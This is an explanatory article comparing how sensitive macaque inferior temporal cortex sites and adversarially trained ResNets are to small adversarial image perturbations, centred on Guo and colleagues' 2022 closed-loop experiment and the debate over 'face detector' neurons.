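# Adversarial Sensitivity of Primate Inferior Temporal Neurons and Adversarially Trained Networks

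## IT neurons, adversarial images and adversarially trained networks

The inferior temporal (IT) cortex is the last stage of the ventral visual pathway, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in monkeys and humans. Its neurons respond to complex image features, and neuroscientists long expected these responses to stay stable when a photograph changes by an amount people can hardly see. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this expectation in a monkey by computing small pixel changes, each aimed at a single recording site in IT cortex. The sites were slightly more sensitive to these changes than the units of two artificial networks trained to resist them, but about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network. The finding matters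 because many researchers believe that biological vision is much more robust than artificial vision.

### IT cortex and how researchers record from it

A visual signal passes through roughly six stages of processing before it reaches IT cortex. Neurons in the early stages respond to local patterns such as edges, while researchers have found neurons in IT cortex that respond to faces, hands, bodies or particular objects. The field no longer considers these cells pure detectors, but Guo and colleagues explain that it still takes seriously each cell's rank order of preferences, meaning which categories of object make it fire most and which least. Many researchers think a stable rank order helps an animal recognise the same object in different scenes.

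Researchers record from these neurons with Utah arrays, small plates with a grid of needle electrodes, which surgeons press into the surface of the cortex. The monkey in the 2022 experiment had two arrays in IT cortex, with 99 channels each. An electrode usually picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, from several neighbouring cells at once. Researchers often pool those spikes and treat the electrode as one "neural site", so a site is seldom a single neuron.

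During a session, the monkey keeps its gaze on a fixed point while photographs appear one after another. Guo and colleagues showed each image for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for another 100. Because signals take time to travel from the eye to IT cortex, they measured a site's response to an image by counting the spikes that arrived between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared. This count varies between showings of the same image, so experimenters repeat images and average the counts.

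Recording sites also differ considerably in their range of firing rates. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded one site whose responses to 50 natural photographs ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second, and another whose responses ranged from only 27 to 164. A change of 50 spikes per second is modest at the first site and large at the second, so raw firing rates are a poor basis for comparing sites, let alone for comparing a site with an artificial network.

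The artificial counterpart is an image-classification network such as a ResNet, a widely used type of deep network. It passes an image through many layers of computation. The layer just before the final classifier holds a list of numbers, one per unit. The classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. Guo and colleagues treat IT cortex as loosely equivalent to the layer before the classifier. Both sit near the end of a long chain of processing, and both hold information about objects that weighted sums can extract. They cite Majaj and colleagues (2015), who found that simple weighted sums of IT firing rates predict how well people recognise objects.

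The comparison between network units and neural sites is loose. A network unit gives exactly the same number each time it receives the same image, but a neural site gives a noisy spike count from a few cells. The network's classifier also uses the layer's output directly, while nobody knows exactly how later brain areas use the output of IT cortex, or whether they correct errors in it.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to find them

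An adversarial perturbation is a small pixel change chosen to alter a system's response or decision as much as possible. For a classifier *f*, write *x* for the original photograph (the clean image), *y* for its correct label and δ for the change. A loss function *L* measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The attacker then looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

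The limit ε is the perturbation size. Without it the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a lorry. Researchers usually measure the length of δ with either the ℓ2 norm or the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

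Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual search method. It starts from a small random δ inside the limit. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, in other words how steeply the loss would rise if that value went up a little. It moves δ a fixed distance α in the direction of steepest increase. If the new δ is longer than ε, the algorithm shrinks it back to length ε, which is the "projection", and it also keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Then it repeats. With the ℓ2 norm, one step is

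$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right),\qquad g=\nabla_\delta L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where Π stands for the projection. (The method climbs the loss here, despite the word "descent" in its name.) A serious attack runs for a hundred steps or more, often from many random starts, and keeps the best result.

PGD doesn't require a classification loss. If *L* is instead the response of one unit inside the network, PGD looks for the tiny image change that changes that unit's response the most. This version can also be applied to neurons, but it needs gradients. A white-box attack uses the exact gradients of the system under attack, which requires that system's full wiring and weights. Nobody has these for a monkey's brain, so Guo and colleagues took the gradients from an artificial network fitted to the recorded responses.

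PGD is also not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so any sensitivity measured with it is a lower bound. A system may survive an attack only because the attack is weak. In 2020 Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks with no settings to tune, and ran it on defences that other groups had already published. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), 48 of 49 deterministic defences were less robust than originally reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30.

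### How large is ε = 1?

From here on, ε is an ℓ2 length measured with pixel values from 0 to 1, unless stated otherwise. The standard input for these networks is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount *c*, the ℓ2 length of the change is *c* × √150,528, or about 388*c*. A length of 1 therefore corresponds to a change of about 0.0026 per value, which is two thirds of one level on the 256-level scale that ordinary image files use.

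A perturbation of the same length looks different when it is concentrated in one place. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes each of its three color values by 1, which gives ε = √3, or about 1.73. A perturbation of ε = 1 is therefore smaller than the change from flipping one pixel.

| ε (ℓ2) | Change per value if spread evenly, in 8-bit levels | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
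| 1 | 0.66 | smallest size in the 2022 monkey experiment |
| 1.73 | 1.1 | one pixel turned from black to white |
| 3 | 2.0 | limit used to train the two robust networks of 2022 |
| 6.1 | 4 | most that an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows |
| 10 | 6.6 | a size at which Guo and colleagues pushed sites beyond their response to preferred images |
| 48.7 | 32 | most that an ℓ∞ limit of 32/255 allows |
| 388 | 255 | an all-black image turned all white |

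Two of these rows give ℓ2 lengths converted from ℓ∞ limits, which many papers use. If no value may change by more than 32/255, the ℓ2 length is greatest when every value changes by exactly that much, which gives 388 × 32/255 = 48.7. One well-known experiment on people used this limit, and its maximum ℓ2 length is nearly fifty times that of the smallest perturbation in the monkey work. Perturbations described as "small" in different studies can therefore have very different ℓ2 lengths.

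The table has two limitations. PGD changes the pixels that matter most to the response more than the others, so at ε = 1 some values move by several levels and many hardly move. The conversions also hold only for this image size. On an image with sides twice as long, ε = 1 is spread over four times as many values and changes each half as much.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is among the most widely used defences. An ordinary, or "standard", network learns by adjusting its parameters θ to reduce the loss on clean photographs. Adversarial training reduces the loss on photographs that have already been perturbed to fool the network in its current state. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, give the objective in its usual form, a minimum over a maximum:

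$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximization and the outer minimization. For each batch of photographs, the training program runs a short PGD attack on every photograph (the inner step), then adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the attacked versions correctly (the outer step). It attacks the next batch using the updated network, so the perturbations adapt as the network changes. The result is a "robust" network, whose outputs change little within distance ε of a typical photograph.

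The adversarial training objective is defined only on the network's final output and has no term for individual units in the layer before the classifier. The responses of those units do become much more stable in a robust network, but as a by-product of training, which is a caveat when the same units are used as a benchmark for neurons.

Adversarial training is slow because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Attacks during training are therefore much shorter than those in testing, often only three steps. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust networks with published figures for the same architectures without adversarial training. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000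 categories, the robust networks were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

Researchers score robust networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack found within a set limit. On ImageNet, the usual test is AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists 62.3% on this test for the strongest of its four networks, a large transformer called Swin-L. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% on the same test with a network of a billion parameters trained on more than a billion images.

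Robust networks have thus improved well beyond the ResNets that Guo and colleagues compared with the monkey's neurons in 2022. The most similar network in the comparison by Reznik and colleagues is a ResNet-101, at 42.2%. It is only a stand-in for the earlier networks, because it is deeper than the ResNet-50 of 2022 and was trained with a different norm. The two papers also tested on different samples of images, which could explain a gap of two or three points but not one of 20 to 30. Most of this progress is already a couple of years old. The result of Wang and colleagues dates from 2024, as does the newest entry Bunzel found on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard.

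### The belief under test, and why random noise could not test it

Guo and colleagues open with the sentence "Visual systems of primates are the gold standard of robust perception", then question two beliefs that people infer from it. The first is that primate vision withstands small perturbations that break artificial networks. The second, which matters more to engineers, is that a network built to imitate the neural representations behind primate vision would share their robustness.

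Guo and colleagues admit that they, like others in the field, had thought it unlikely that IT neurons would react to perturbations people can barely see. This expectation was reasonable, because people easily recognise objects in images that completely fool a standard network. Decades of recordings had also shown that IT neurons tolerate much bigger changes, such as an object moving, growing or appearing against a new background.

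But moving an object across the screen changes the pixels enormously, and a neuron's tolerance of that change is little evidence that it tolerates small changes to a given photograph. Nobody had searched for the small changes that would most disrupt the neuron's response. Biological vision was like a defence that has yet to face a strong attack, and the record of published defences suggests that robustness claimed before such a test is unreliable.

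Adding random noise to photographs would not reveal how sensitive neurons are to the worst perturbations. Suppose that, close to a given photograph, a site's response changes linearly with the pixels, with gradient *g*. The worst perturbation of length ε points along *g* and changes the response by ε‖*g*‖. A random perturbation of the same length is almost perpendicular to *g*, as are nearly all directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Its typical effect is smaller than the worst case by a factor of √150,528, or about 388.

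Trying more random directions hardly helps. A five-hour session at five images per second allows 90,000 presentations. Even if each one showed a different random variation of the same photograph, and the neurons had no noise, the most effective variation would produce only a little over 1% of the worst-case effect. Real neurons' spike counts fluctuate from one presentation to the next, which could easily mask an effect that small.

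Real responses do not stay proportional to pixel changes as those changes grow, so the exact factor should not be taken literally. The recordings do support the argument qualitatively. Gaussian noise changed the responses of IT sites much less than model-designed perturbations of the same size did. So did blending the photograph slightly towards one from another category, even though that is a less arbitrary change than noise. Guo and colleagues think this is why neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive these neurons are.

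## How the responses of single IT sites were attacked

Guo and colleagues used a network fitted to the monkey's neurons to find the few directions that affect a neuron's response. Every night they corrected the network with that day's recorded responses. They repeated this for six days on 21 neural sites.

### What counts as sensitivity

Take one site and write $r(x)$ for its average response to a clean image $x$. The site's image-specific sensitivity is the largest change in this response that any perturbation within the limit ε can cause:

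$$S(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\big|\,r(x)-r(x+\delta)\,\big|$$

Because the definition takes an absolute value, a perturbation that lowers a site's response counts as much as one that raises it by the same number of spikes. The definition also uses no category label, so it measures how much the spike count changes, not whether the monkey would still recognise the dog in the photograph.

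A site can be easier to disturb on one photograph than on another, so Guo and colleagues average over many clean images $x_1,\dots,x_N$. They then divide by σ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean images:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}S(x_n,\varepsilon)$$

This is the normalized adversarial sensitivity. Dividing by σ makes sites with different firing ranges comparable. Gaziv and colleagues, who use the same kind of unit, note that a site's weakest and strongest responses to natural photographs are roughly 4σ apart. By that rule, σ is about 60 spikes per second at the more active of their two example sites and about 34 at the other, so a change of 50 spikes per second is 0.8σ at the first site and 1.5σ at the second.

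A normalized sensitivity of 1 is a big effect. If a site's responses follow a bell curve, its responses to two randomly chosen photographs differ by 1.1σ on average, so a barely visible perturbation with a sensitivity of 1 changes the response nearly as much as switching to another photograph. Dividing by σ cancels the spikes per second, so the same formula works for a network unit, whose output has no physical unit.

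### A network as a stand-in for the monkey

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo had already used networks to design images for neurons in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*. Their images pushed sites in V4, an earlier area of the ventral pathway, beyond their natural levels of activity. In the usual "closed-loop" experiment, as described in the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, researchers train a network to predict recorded responses, use it to synthesise images that should excite particular units as much as possible, then show these images to the real neurons to check the prediction. Guo and colleagues added the tight constraint that each new image stay within ε of an existing photograph. They also fed the measured responses back into the model and repeated the process.

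The starting model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ε = 2, and it served only to find perturbations. The robust networks whose units were compared with the neurons were trained at ε = 3.

An adversarially trained network guided the attacks on the neurons. A standard network would probably make a poor guide, because its units respond strongly to tiny pixel patterns that are peculiar to that network. An attack computed on it would use the whole budget ε on those patterns, and if the monkey's neurons do not respond to them as well, the recorded responses would hardly change. Adversarial training removes much of this sensitivity. With too much of it, the model would hardly react to small changes and might miss real weaknesses in the neurons, so a moderate training limit seems a reasonable compromise. The model must also predict responses to ordinary photographs. Gaziv and colleagues count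 robust ResNet-50s among the leading models of the ventral stream, and three years later they still used the same variant and the same layer.

That layer, labeled 4.0, is the first block of the network's last stage and the 14th of its 16 blocks. For a standard input image, its output is a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 features at each, or 100,352 numbers. The simplest mapping for predicting one neural site would give each number its own weight, but a day of recording yields far too few responses to estimate that many weights reliably. Gaziv and colleagues, for example, used between 10,000 and 11,000 photographs, each shown twice, to fit their mappings.

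Guo and colleagues therefore used a factorised mapping, which they took from Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*. It splits the weights of each site into a spatial mask $m$, for where in the image the site is sensitive, and a list of feature weights $w$, for what it is sensitive to. With $c_{ijk}$ for the value of feature $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, the predicted response of site $n$ is

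$$\hat r_n=\sum_{i,j,k} c_{ijk}\,m_{ijn}\,w_{kn}$$

The mapping needs 2,097 parameters per site (49 mask values and 2,048 feature weights) instead of 100,352. But it assumes that a site prefers the same features at every position where it responds.

Klindt and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated neurons taken from an image-classification network, so they knew the correct answer. With few images, a mapping with separate weights for every position and feature did clearly worse than the factorised one. The lack of data limited the estimate of each neuron's location more than the estimate of its features. Location should be easier to estimate on a 7 × 7 grid than in their simulation, which had 32 × 32 possible positions.

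Two arrays with about a hundred electrodes each yielded only twenty-one sites, but such losses are normal. Gaziv and colleagues implanted two or three arrays per monkey and got about ten usable sites per experiment. They kept a site only if its responses to the same images correlated at 0.3 or more across repeated showings.

### The loop, day by day

The model first needs responses to ordinary photographs, so that the researchers have something to fit the mapping to. Once it predicts a site's responses, PGD can work on the model as if it were the site. For each site and each photograph, Guo and colleagues ran the search in both directions:

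$$\delta^{\uparrow}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\hat r(x+\delta),\qquad \delta^{\downarrow}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\hat r(x+\delta)$$

Finding the largest absolute change in a site's response requires attacks in both directions, because that change may be a rise or a fall. The two directions are unlikely to be equally effective, partly because a spike count cannot drop below zero, which leaves less room for a decrease than for an increase. In preliminary work, Gaziv and colleagues found that attempts to lower a site's activity usually had weaker effects than attempts to raise it, so they concentrated on increases.

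With 21 sites and two directions, each photograph has 42 perturbed versions at each value of ε. Ten photographs at five values of ε would make 2,100 images, and showing each of them 40 times would take more than four and a half hours at five images per second. Experimenters therefore have to choose between testing many perturbations and measuring each one precisely.

The next day the monkey saw the perturbed photographs for 100 milliseconds each. They were 8 degrees of visual angle wide, which is about 8 centimetres at a viewing distance of 57 centimetres. In such a session, according to Gaziv and colleagues, the monkey starts each trial by fixating on a dot for 300 milliseconds, then sees eight images in a row and gets a drink if its gaze has stayed near the dot. Clean and perturbed images appear in random order. The order matters because neurons adapt. Their response to an image can change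 because a similar one came just before, and a perturbed photograph looks almost exactly like its original.

Overnight, Guo and colleagues refitted the whole model, both the ResNet layers and the mapping, with the day's recordings. They then used it to compute new perturbations, which they showed the next day.

Refitting helps because it corrects the model where an attack failed. Suppose the model predicts that a faint texture on a dog's ear will double a site's response, but the recorded response doesn't change. After refitting, the model should no longer predict a big effect for that texture, so the next PGD run has to try a different change. If another texture did raise the response, the refitted model assigns it a larger effect and the next attack uses more of it. Natural photographs alone would rarely reveal the effect of one faint texture, because two photographs hardly ever differ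 only in that way.

The attacks became much stronger over the week. At ε = 1, the sensitivity measured on the sixth day was 2.7 times that measured on the second. If the gain was even across the four nights of refitting in between, each night added about 28%. Had the researchers stopped after the first round of attacks, they would have reported a sensitivity lower by the same factor of 2.7.

Better attacks are a more plausible explanation for a rise over several days than a change in the neurons themselves, although IT cortex does change with experience. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex following object training* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared three monkeys that had learned to tell eight objects apart with three that had not. The median selectivity of recording sites for these objects was 63% higher in the trained animals.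 That difference followed training with rewards for correct choices, yet it is far smaller than a 2.7-fold rise within a few days in an animal that only had to hold its gaze. The comparison is rough because selectivity and adversarial sensitivity are different measures.

The two controls, Gaussian noise and a slight blend towards another category, had much weaker effects than these attacks. For a photograph $x$ and a photograph $x'$ from another category, the blend adds

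$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{x'-x}{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2}$$

Two unrelated photographs are typically on the order of 100 units apart in ℓ2 distance, so at ε = 1 the blend contains only about 1% of the other photograph. The blend is the stricter control because it has the edges and shapes of a real scene and moves towards an image that the site may well respond to differently.

### Why the true sensitivity may be higher

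The measured sensitivity of a neural site should be read as a lower bound for two reasons. PGD can miss the worst perturbation even when it has exact gradients. The search also looks for the perturbations that most affect the model, and the site itself may respond more strongly to others that nobody tried.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much an imperfect model can miss. Assume again that the response changes linearly near the photograph, with gradient $g$. The model has a somewhat different gradient $\hat g$, and its strongest perturbation is $\varepsilon\,\hat g/\lVert\hat g\rVert$. At the real site this changes the response by

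$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g\cdot\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The attack therefore achieves a fraction cos θ of the worst case, ε‖g‖.

A model whose direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with the right one still does almost 40 times better than a random direction, whose cosine is about 1/388. This is why a mediocre model can reveal a sensitivity that noise leaves hidden. The same formula also limits how strong the early attacks could have been. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so if the attacks of the sixth day were 2.7 times as strong as those of the second, the second day's attacks reached at most 1/2.7, or 37%, of the worst case. We cannot tell from this calculation how close the sixth day's attacks came to the worst case. The linear approximation is again only a rough guide, though it is most likely to hold at ε =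 1.

A good score on ordinary photographs does not guarantee a large cosine. The fitted models of Gaziv and colleagues had average accuracies between 0.65 and 0.79 on photographs they had not seen, after correction for noise in the recordings, but they generally predicted larger effects than the monkeys' neurons showed. Gaziv and colleagues also ran a simulation in which units of the same ResNet replaced the monkey's neurons, so the model had exactly the right network and only the mapping had to be fitted. Even with as many mapping images as ImageNet contains, precision (the size of the intended effect relative to the side effects on other sites) was five times lower than predicted. Small errors in a mapping can evidently make a finely tuned perturbation much less precise.

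Experimental conditions probably weaken the attacks further. PGD computes each perturbation for a photograph in one fixed position, but a monkey's gaze is never perfectly still. Gaziv and colleagues accepted trials in which it strayed by up to 2.5 degrees, and in some cases up to 4. An image of 224 pixels across 8 degrees has 28 pixels per degree, so a gaze shift of half a degree moves the image on the retina by 14 pixels. The display can also remove part of the perturbation if the software rounds each colour value to one of the usual 256 levels. Changes of less than half a level then disappear, and many of the changes at ε = 1 are that small.

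### How noise can pass for sensitivity

Noise can instead inflate the measurement. Because the definition uses absolute values, the obvious estimate is the average absolute change measured across photographs. But spike counts are noisy, so the average counts with and without a perturbation differ a little even if the perturbation has no effect, and taking the absolute value makes every difference count as a positive effect.

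Suppose a site does not react to perturbations at all. An experimenter tests four photographs, two with perturbations that should raise the response and two with perturbations that should lower it. All the measured changes, in spikes per second, are noise:

| Photograph | Model's prediction | Measured change | Absolute change | Signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rise | +8 | 8 | +8 |
| B | rise | −6 | 6 | −6 |
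| C | fall | +9 | 9 | −9 |
| D | fall | −7 | 7 | +7 |
| Average | | | 7.5 | 0 |

The absolute changes average 7.5 spikes per second, although the site has no sensitivity. The last column shows what Guo and colleagues did instead. They counted a change as positive if it went in the direction an earlier model had predicted, and as negative if it went the other way. Noise agrees with the prediction about half the time and contradicts it the other half, so it cancels. (With four photographs it would seldom cancel as exactly as it does here.)

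If the perturbations do work, the signed average finds the effect. Add a true change of 20 spikes per second in the predicted direction to each photograph, with the same noise as before. The signed changes become 28, 14, 11 and 27, which average 20. In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat S_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{\sigma N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_n\,\big[r(x_n+\delta_n)-r(x_n)\big],\qquad s_n=\operatorname{sign}\big[\hat r(x_n+\delta_n)-\hat r(x_n)\big]$$

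Here $r$ stands for the measured averages and $\hat r$ for the earlier model's predictions. The model has to be an earlier one because a model refitted on the same recordings would have fitted some of their noise. Its predictions would then agree with the noise more often than chance, and the false sensitivity would return.

Adding photographs does not reduce the bias of the absolute estimate. If the noise in each difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the absolute changes average about 0.8*s* however many there are. Only more showings of each image reduce *s*. For example, a site is fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, if the standard deviation of its responses to repeated showings of one image equals that of its true responses across photographs. With two showings of each clean and perturbed image, the absolute estimate for such a site would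 be 0.8 even if its true sensitivity were zero. With 40 showings, it would still be 0.18.

Many IT experiments use repeat counts at the upper end of this range. Gaziv and colleagues typically showed each test image 40 times, and *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* used 25 to 50 repeats per image. Guo and colleagues set a minimum of only two. With so few repeats, an estimate from absolute values would hardly have been reliable, particularly at ε = 1, where the true effects are smallest.

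The signed estimator subtracts any real change in response that goes in the direction opposite to the prediction, even though such a change counts as sensitivity under the definition. If every perturbation changed a site's response by 20 spikes per second and the model got the direction wrong for one in ten, the estimate would be 16 spikes per second. The signed estimator therefore again errs towards making the neurons look more robust than they are.

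Gaziv and colleagues solved the same problem differently. They measured how much a perturbation aimed at one group of sites disturbed the others. They expressed this disturbance as a length, which noise can only inflate and which has no sign to compare with a prediction. To correct for the noise, they estimated it from the variation between repeats and subtracted its square from the square of the measured length.

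### The attack on network units

For the comparison with artificial networks, Guo and colleagues attacked single units in the penultimate layer, just before the classifier. In a ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 units. They used the same definition, with the unit's output in place of the spike count and the spread of its outputs over clean images as σ. The search is much easier because the gradients are exact, so no fitted model is needed to stand in for the system under attack, and the unit's output has no noise, so a signed estimator is unnecessary.

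The attack on each unit ran PGD for 250 steps from each of 100 random starting points, a total of 25,000 gradient steps per photograph. The search first limited the perturbation to 2ε and later tightened the limit to ε. A search confined to a small region can get stuck at a minor local maximum, and the wider initial limit helps it move past one. The final perturbation still obeys the limit ε, so the network was not shown a larger perturbation than the monkey was.

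Picking the largest of 100 measured changes is safe for a network unit, because its responses have no measurement noise. Neural recordings do have noise, and the largest of 100 measurements of pure noise is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero. An experimenter who tried 100 perturbations on a site and kept the one with the largest measured change would therefore appear to find a strong effect even at a site that had none.

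The attack on the units therefore probably comes close to the true maximum, while the attack on the IT sites falls short of it by an unknown amount. This makes the sites look more robust relative to the units than they are. It cannot explain why the sites were slightly more sensitive than the units of the robust networks, because a perfect attack on the sites would only have widened that difference. It may, however, account for part of the tenfold gap between the sites and the units of the standard network.

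## What the recordings showed beside the ResNets

Guo and colleagues tested the 21 sites with 882 perturbed photographs at each value of ε, or 42 per site. They compared the sites with the units of three networks: a standard ResNet-50, a robust ResNet-50 and a robust WideResNet-50-4, which is as deep as a ResNet-50 but has wider layers. Both robust networks were adversarially trained at ε = 3.

The standard units were the most sensitive. Attacks changed their output by more than 10σ, where σ is the output's normal variation. The IT sites changed about a tenth as much, or roughly 1σ. The units of the two robust networks changed slightly less than the IT sites.

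A change of 10σ would be implausibly large for a neuron, because a site's responses to natural photographs cover a range of about 4σ. The change of about 1σ in the monkey's sites is a quarter of that range.

If responses change roughly in proportion to the perturbation, the tenfold gap means that a standard unit's response changes as much at ε = 0.1 as an IT site's does at ε = 1. A perturbation of ε = 0.1 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by about a fifteenth of one 8-bit level, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store.

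The close match with the robust networks depends partly on their training limit, ε. A network trained at a smaller ε should have more sensitive units, and the standard network is the extreme case, with ε at zero. At some ε between 0 and 3, the units would presumably be exactly as sensitive as the sites. The match therefore indicates how sensitive the sites are relative to networks trained at different limits, but it isn't evidence that brains and robust networks become stable in the same way.

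The programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the talk as *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*, but the published title has "may already be" and limits the comparison to "corresponding" biological representations. The softer title fits the data better because the experiment covered 21 sites in one part of one monkey's visual system.

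### Every site, and most photographs

An average over 21 sites could come from a few very sensitive sites and many stable ones. Guo and colleagues therefore looked at how each site's measured sensitivity changed between ε = 1 and ε = 10. The slope was positive at every site they recorded.

The signed estimator makes this a fairly strict test, because a site that did not respond to the perturbations would have a negative slope about as often as a positive one. The probability of all 21 slopes being positive would then be about one in two million. Electrodes on the same array share some noise, so the real probability is higher, but chance is still a poor explanation. A constant measurement error would not explain the slopes either, because it would raise the estimates at ε = 1 and ε = 10 equally.

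To check whether a few fragile photographs could explain the effect, Guo and colleagues examined 100 starting images at three sites, with ten repeats. Most had a positive slope too.

It is hard to tell whether the remaining images really resisted the attack. In the earlier example of a fairly reliable site, with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, averaging ten showings each of the clean and perturbed images still leaves noise of about 0.45σ in the difference between the two averages. A perturbation that truly changes the response by 0.5σ would appear to have the opposite effect about one time in eight. A slope is more reliable because it combines several perturbation sizes, but some slopes would probably be negative even if every image were vulnerable.

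### Making a site prefer the wrong category

Normalized sensitivity measures how much a response changes, but not whether the change alters which category a site prefers. If a site fires 200 spikes per second for pressure gauges and 60 for dogs, a perturbation that adds 50 spikes per second to its response to a dog is a large disturbance, but the resulting 110 is still far below its response to gauges.

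In a separate experiment on 17 sites, Guo and colleagues tested whether perturbations could overturn such a preference. For each site, they took photographs from a category it did not prefer and computed perturbations that should raise its response. They then compared the site's response to the perturbed photographs with its response to clean photographs from its preferred category.

At ε = 10, the sites fired on average at 310 ± 60 spikes per second for perturbed photographs from other categories, 44% above the 216 ± 60 for clean photographs from their preferred categories. The perturbed photographs usually did not look like the preferred category. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) describe a neuron from the experiment that fired most for pressure gauges until a minor perturbation made it respond most strongly to dogs.

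A perturbation of ε = 10 can be visible. If it were concentrated in one place, it could turn a black square of 12 × 12 pixels almost halfway to white. The size of the smallest perturbation that makes a non-preferred photograph as effective as a preferred one therefore matters more. The paper reports this size as slightly over ε = 2.5 in the text but as 4.0 ± 1.6 in the figure caption.

The two numbers may come from different ways of averaging. Suppose two sites each need an extra 100 spikes per second to reach their preferred level. One gains 60 per unit of ε and crosses at ε = 1.7, and the other gains 20 and crosses at ε = 5. The average of these crossing points is 3.3. If we average the responses first, the gain is 40 per unit and the crossing point is 2.5. A few sites with low gains raise the average crossing point much more than they raise the crossing point of the average response. This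 is only a guess about the paper, but it would explain the direction of the discrepancy.

The main conclusion holds whether ε is 2.5 or 4. Spread evenly across the image, these are changes of 1.6 and 2.6 levels per value, respectively, on a 256-level scale. Both are close to the limit of ε = 3 used to train the two robust networks.

### What is left of the "face detector"

A gauge detector in the strict sense would fire strongly if and only if a gauge is in view. The perturbed dog images show that the sites in the experiment were not detectors of this kind, because a picture of a dog could produce a high spike count at a "gauge" site. The images also undermine the weaker idea that a site's rank order of categories is stable, at least if "stable" means unchanged by even the worst perturbation within about ε = 3 or 4.

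The preference still holds for ordinary photographs. Clean gauges drove the example site more than clean dogs did, and a monkey looking around a room is very unlikely to come across one of the designed perturbations. "Prefers gauges" is therefore a fair summary of how the site behaves in normal viewing, though it doesn't hold for every possible image.

The experiment also does not show that any single cell changed its preference, because a perturbation might raise a site's pooled spike count by exciting a neighbouring cell that already responds to gauges.

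Guo and colleagues asked how primate vision can seem so robust when its basic units are so sensitive. In their comment, Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that this is a puzzle only if IT cortex codes object category sparsely, meaning that a few neurons carry the information about each category. They assume that the perturbations did not fool the monkey. If so, a neuron's response can switch from gauges to dogs without changing what the animal sees, which they say rules out a sparse code for category.

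This inference seems a bit too quick. The monkey only had to hold its gaze, so what it perceived is a plausible assumption. More importantly, each attack targeted one site. Even a fairly sparse code could have dozens of gauge neurons. If one fired wrongly, the others would stay quiet and the dog neurons might still fire normally, so its signal would have to compete with theirs. The result rules out a code in which a single neuron determines what the monkey sees. Ruling out sparser codes in general would require attacking many gauge sites at once and testing what the monkey reports.

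Research on face neurons had already given good reasons to doubt the word "detector". Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, looked for images that excite these neurons without being faces. They used an algorithm called XDream, which needs no model of the neuron. A generative network produces synthetic images, the monkey looks at them, and the neuron's responses guide the next set of images. After many rounds, the images drove face neurons about as strongly as real faces did.

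One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and slightly below that rate for other objects. Its response to its evolved images reached 64 spikes per second above background. When people described one of these images in a single word, 19% wrote "face" and 16% wrote "monkey". This image was unusually face-like. Across all 39 images evolved from face neurons, only 4% of the answers were "face", and the most common word was "monkey", at 14%.

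The odd look of synthetic images does not explain these answers. Bardon and colleagues had the generator imitate real photographs of faces, and people most often described the imitations as "face" (30%), "man" (20%) or "woman" (13%). Still, the evolved images were not arbitrary patterns, since people who had to choose among five categories picked "face" more often for images from face neurons than for images from other neurons. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that tend to occur in faces, not to the category itself.

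Other recordings point to similar features. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream are consistent with hierarchical error signals* reports that neurons in posterior IT, the first part of IT cortex where researchers have found specialisation for faces, respond mainly to features around the eyes. In the same study, 21 of the 82 screened images with face parts in various positions each drove the population to more than 90% of its response to a correctly arranged face.

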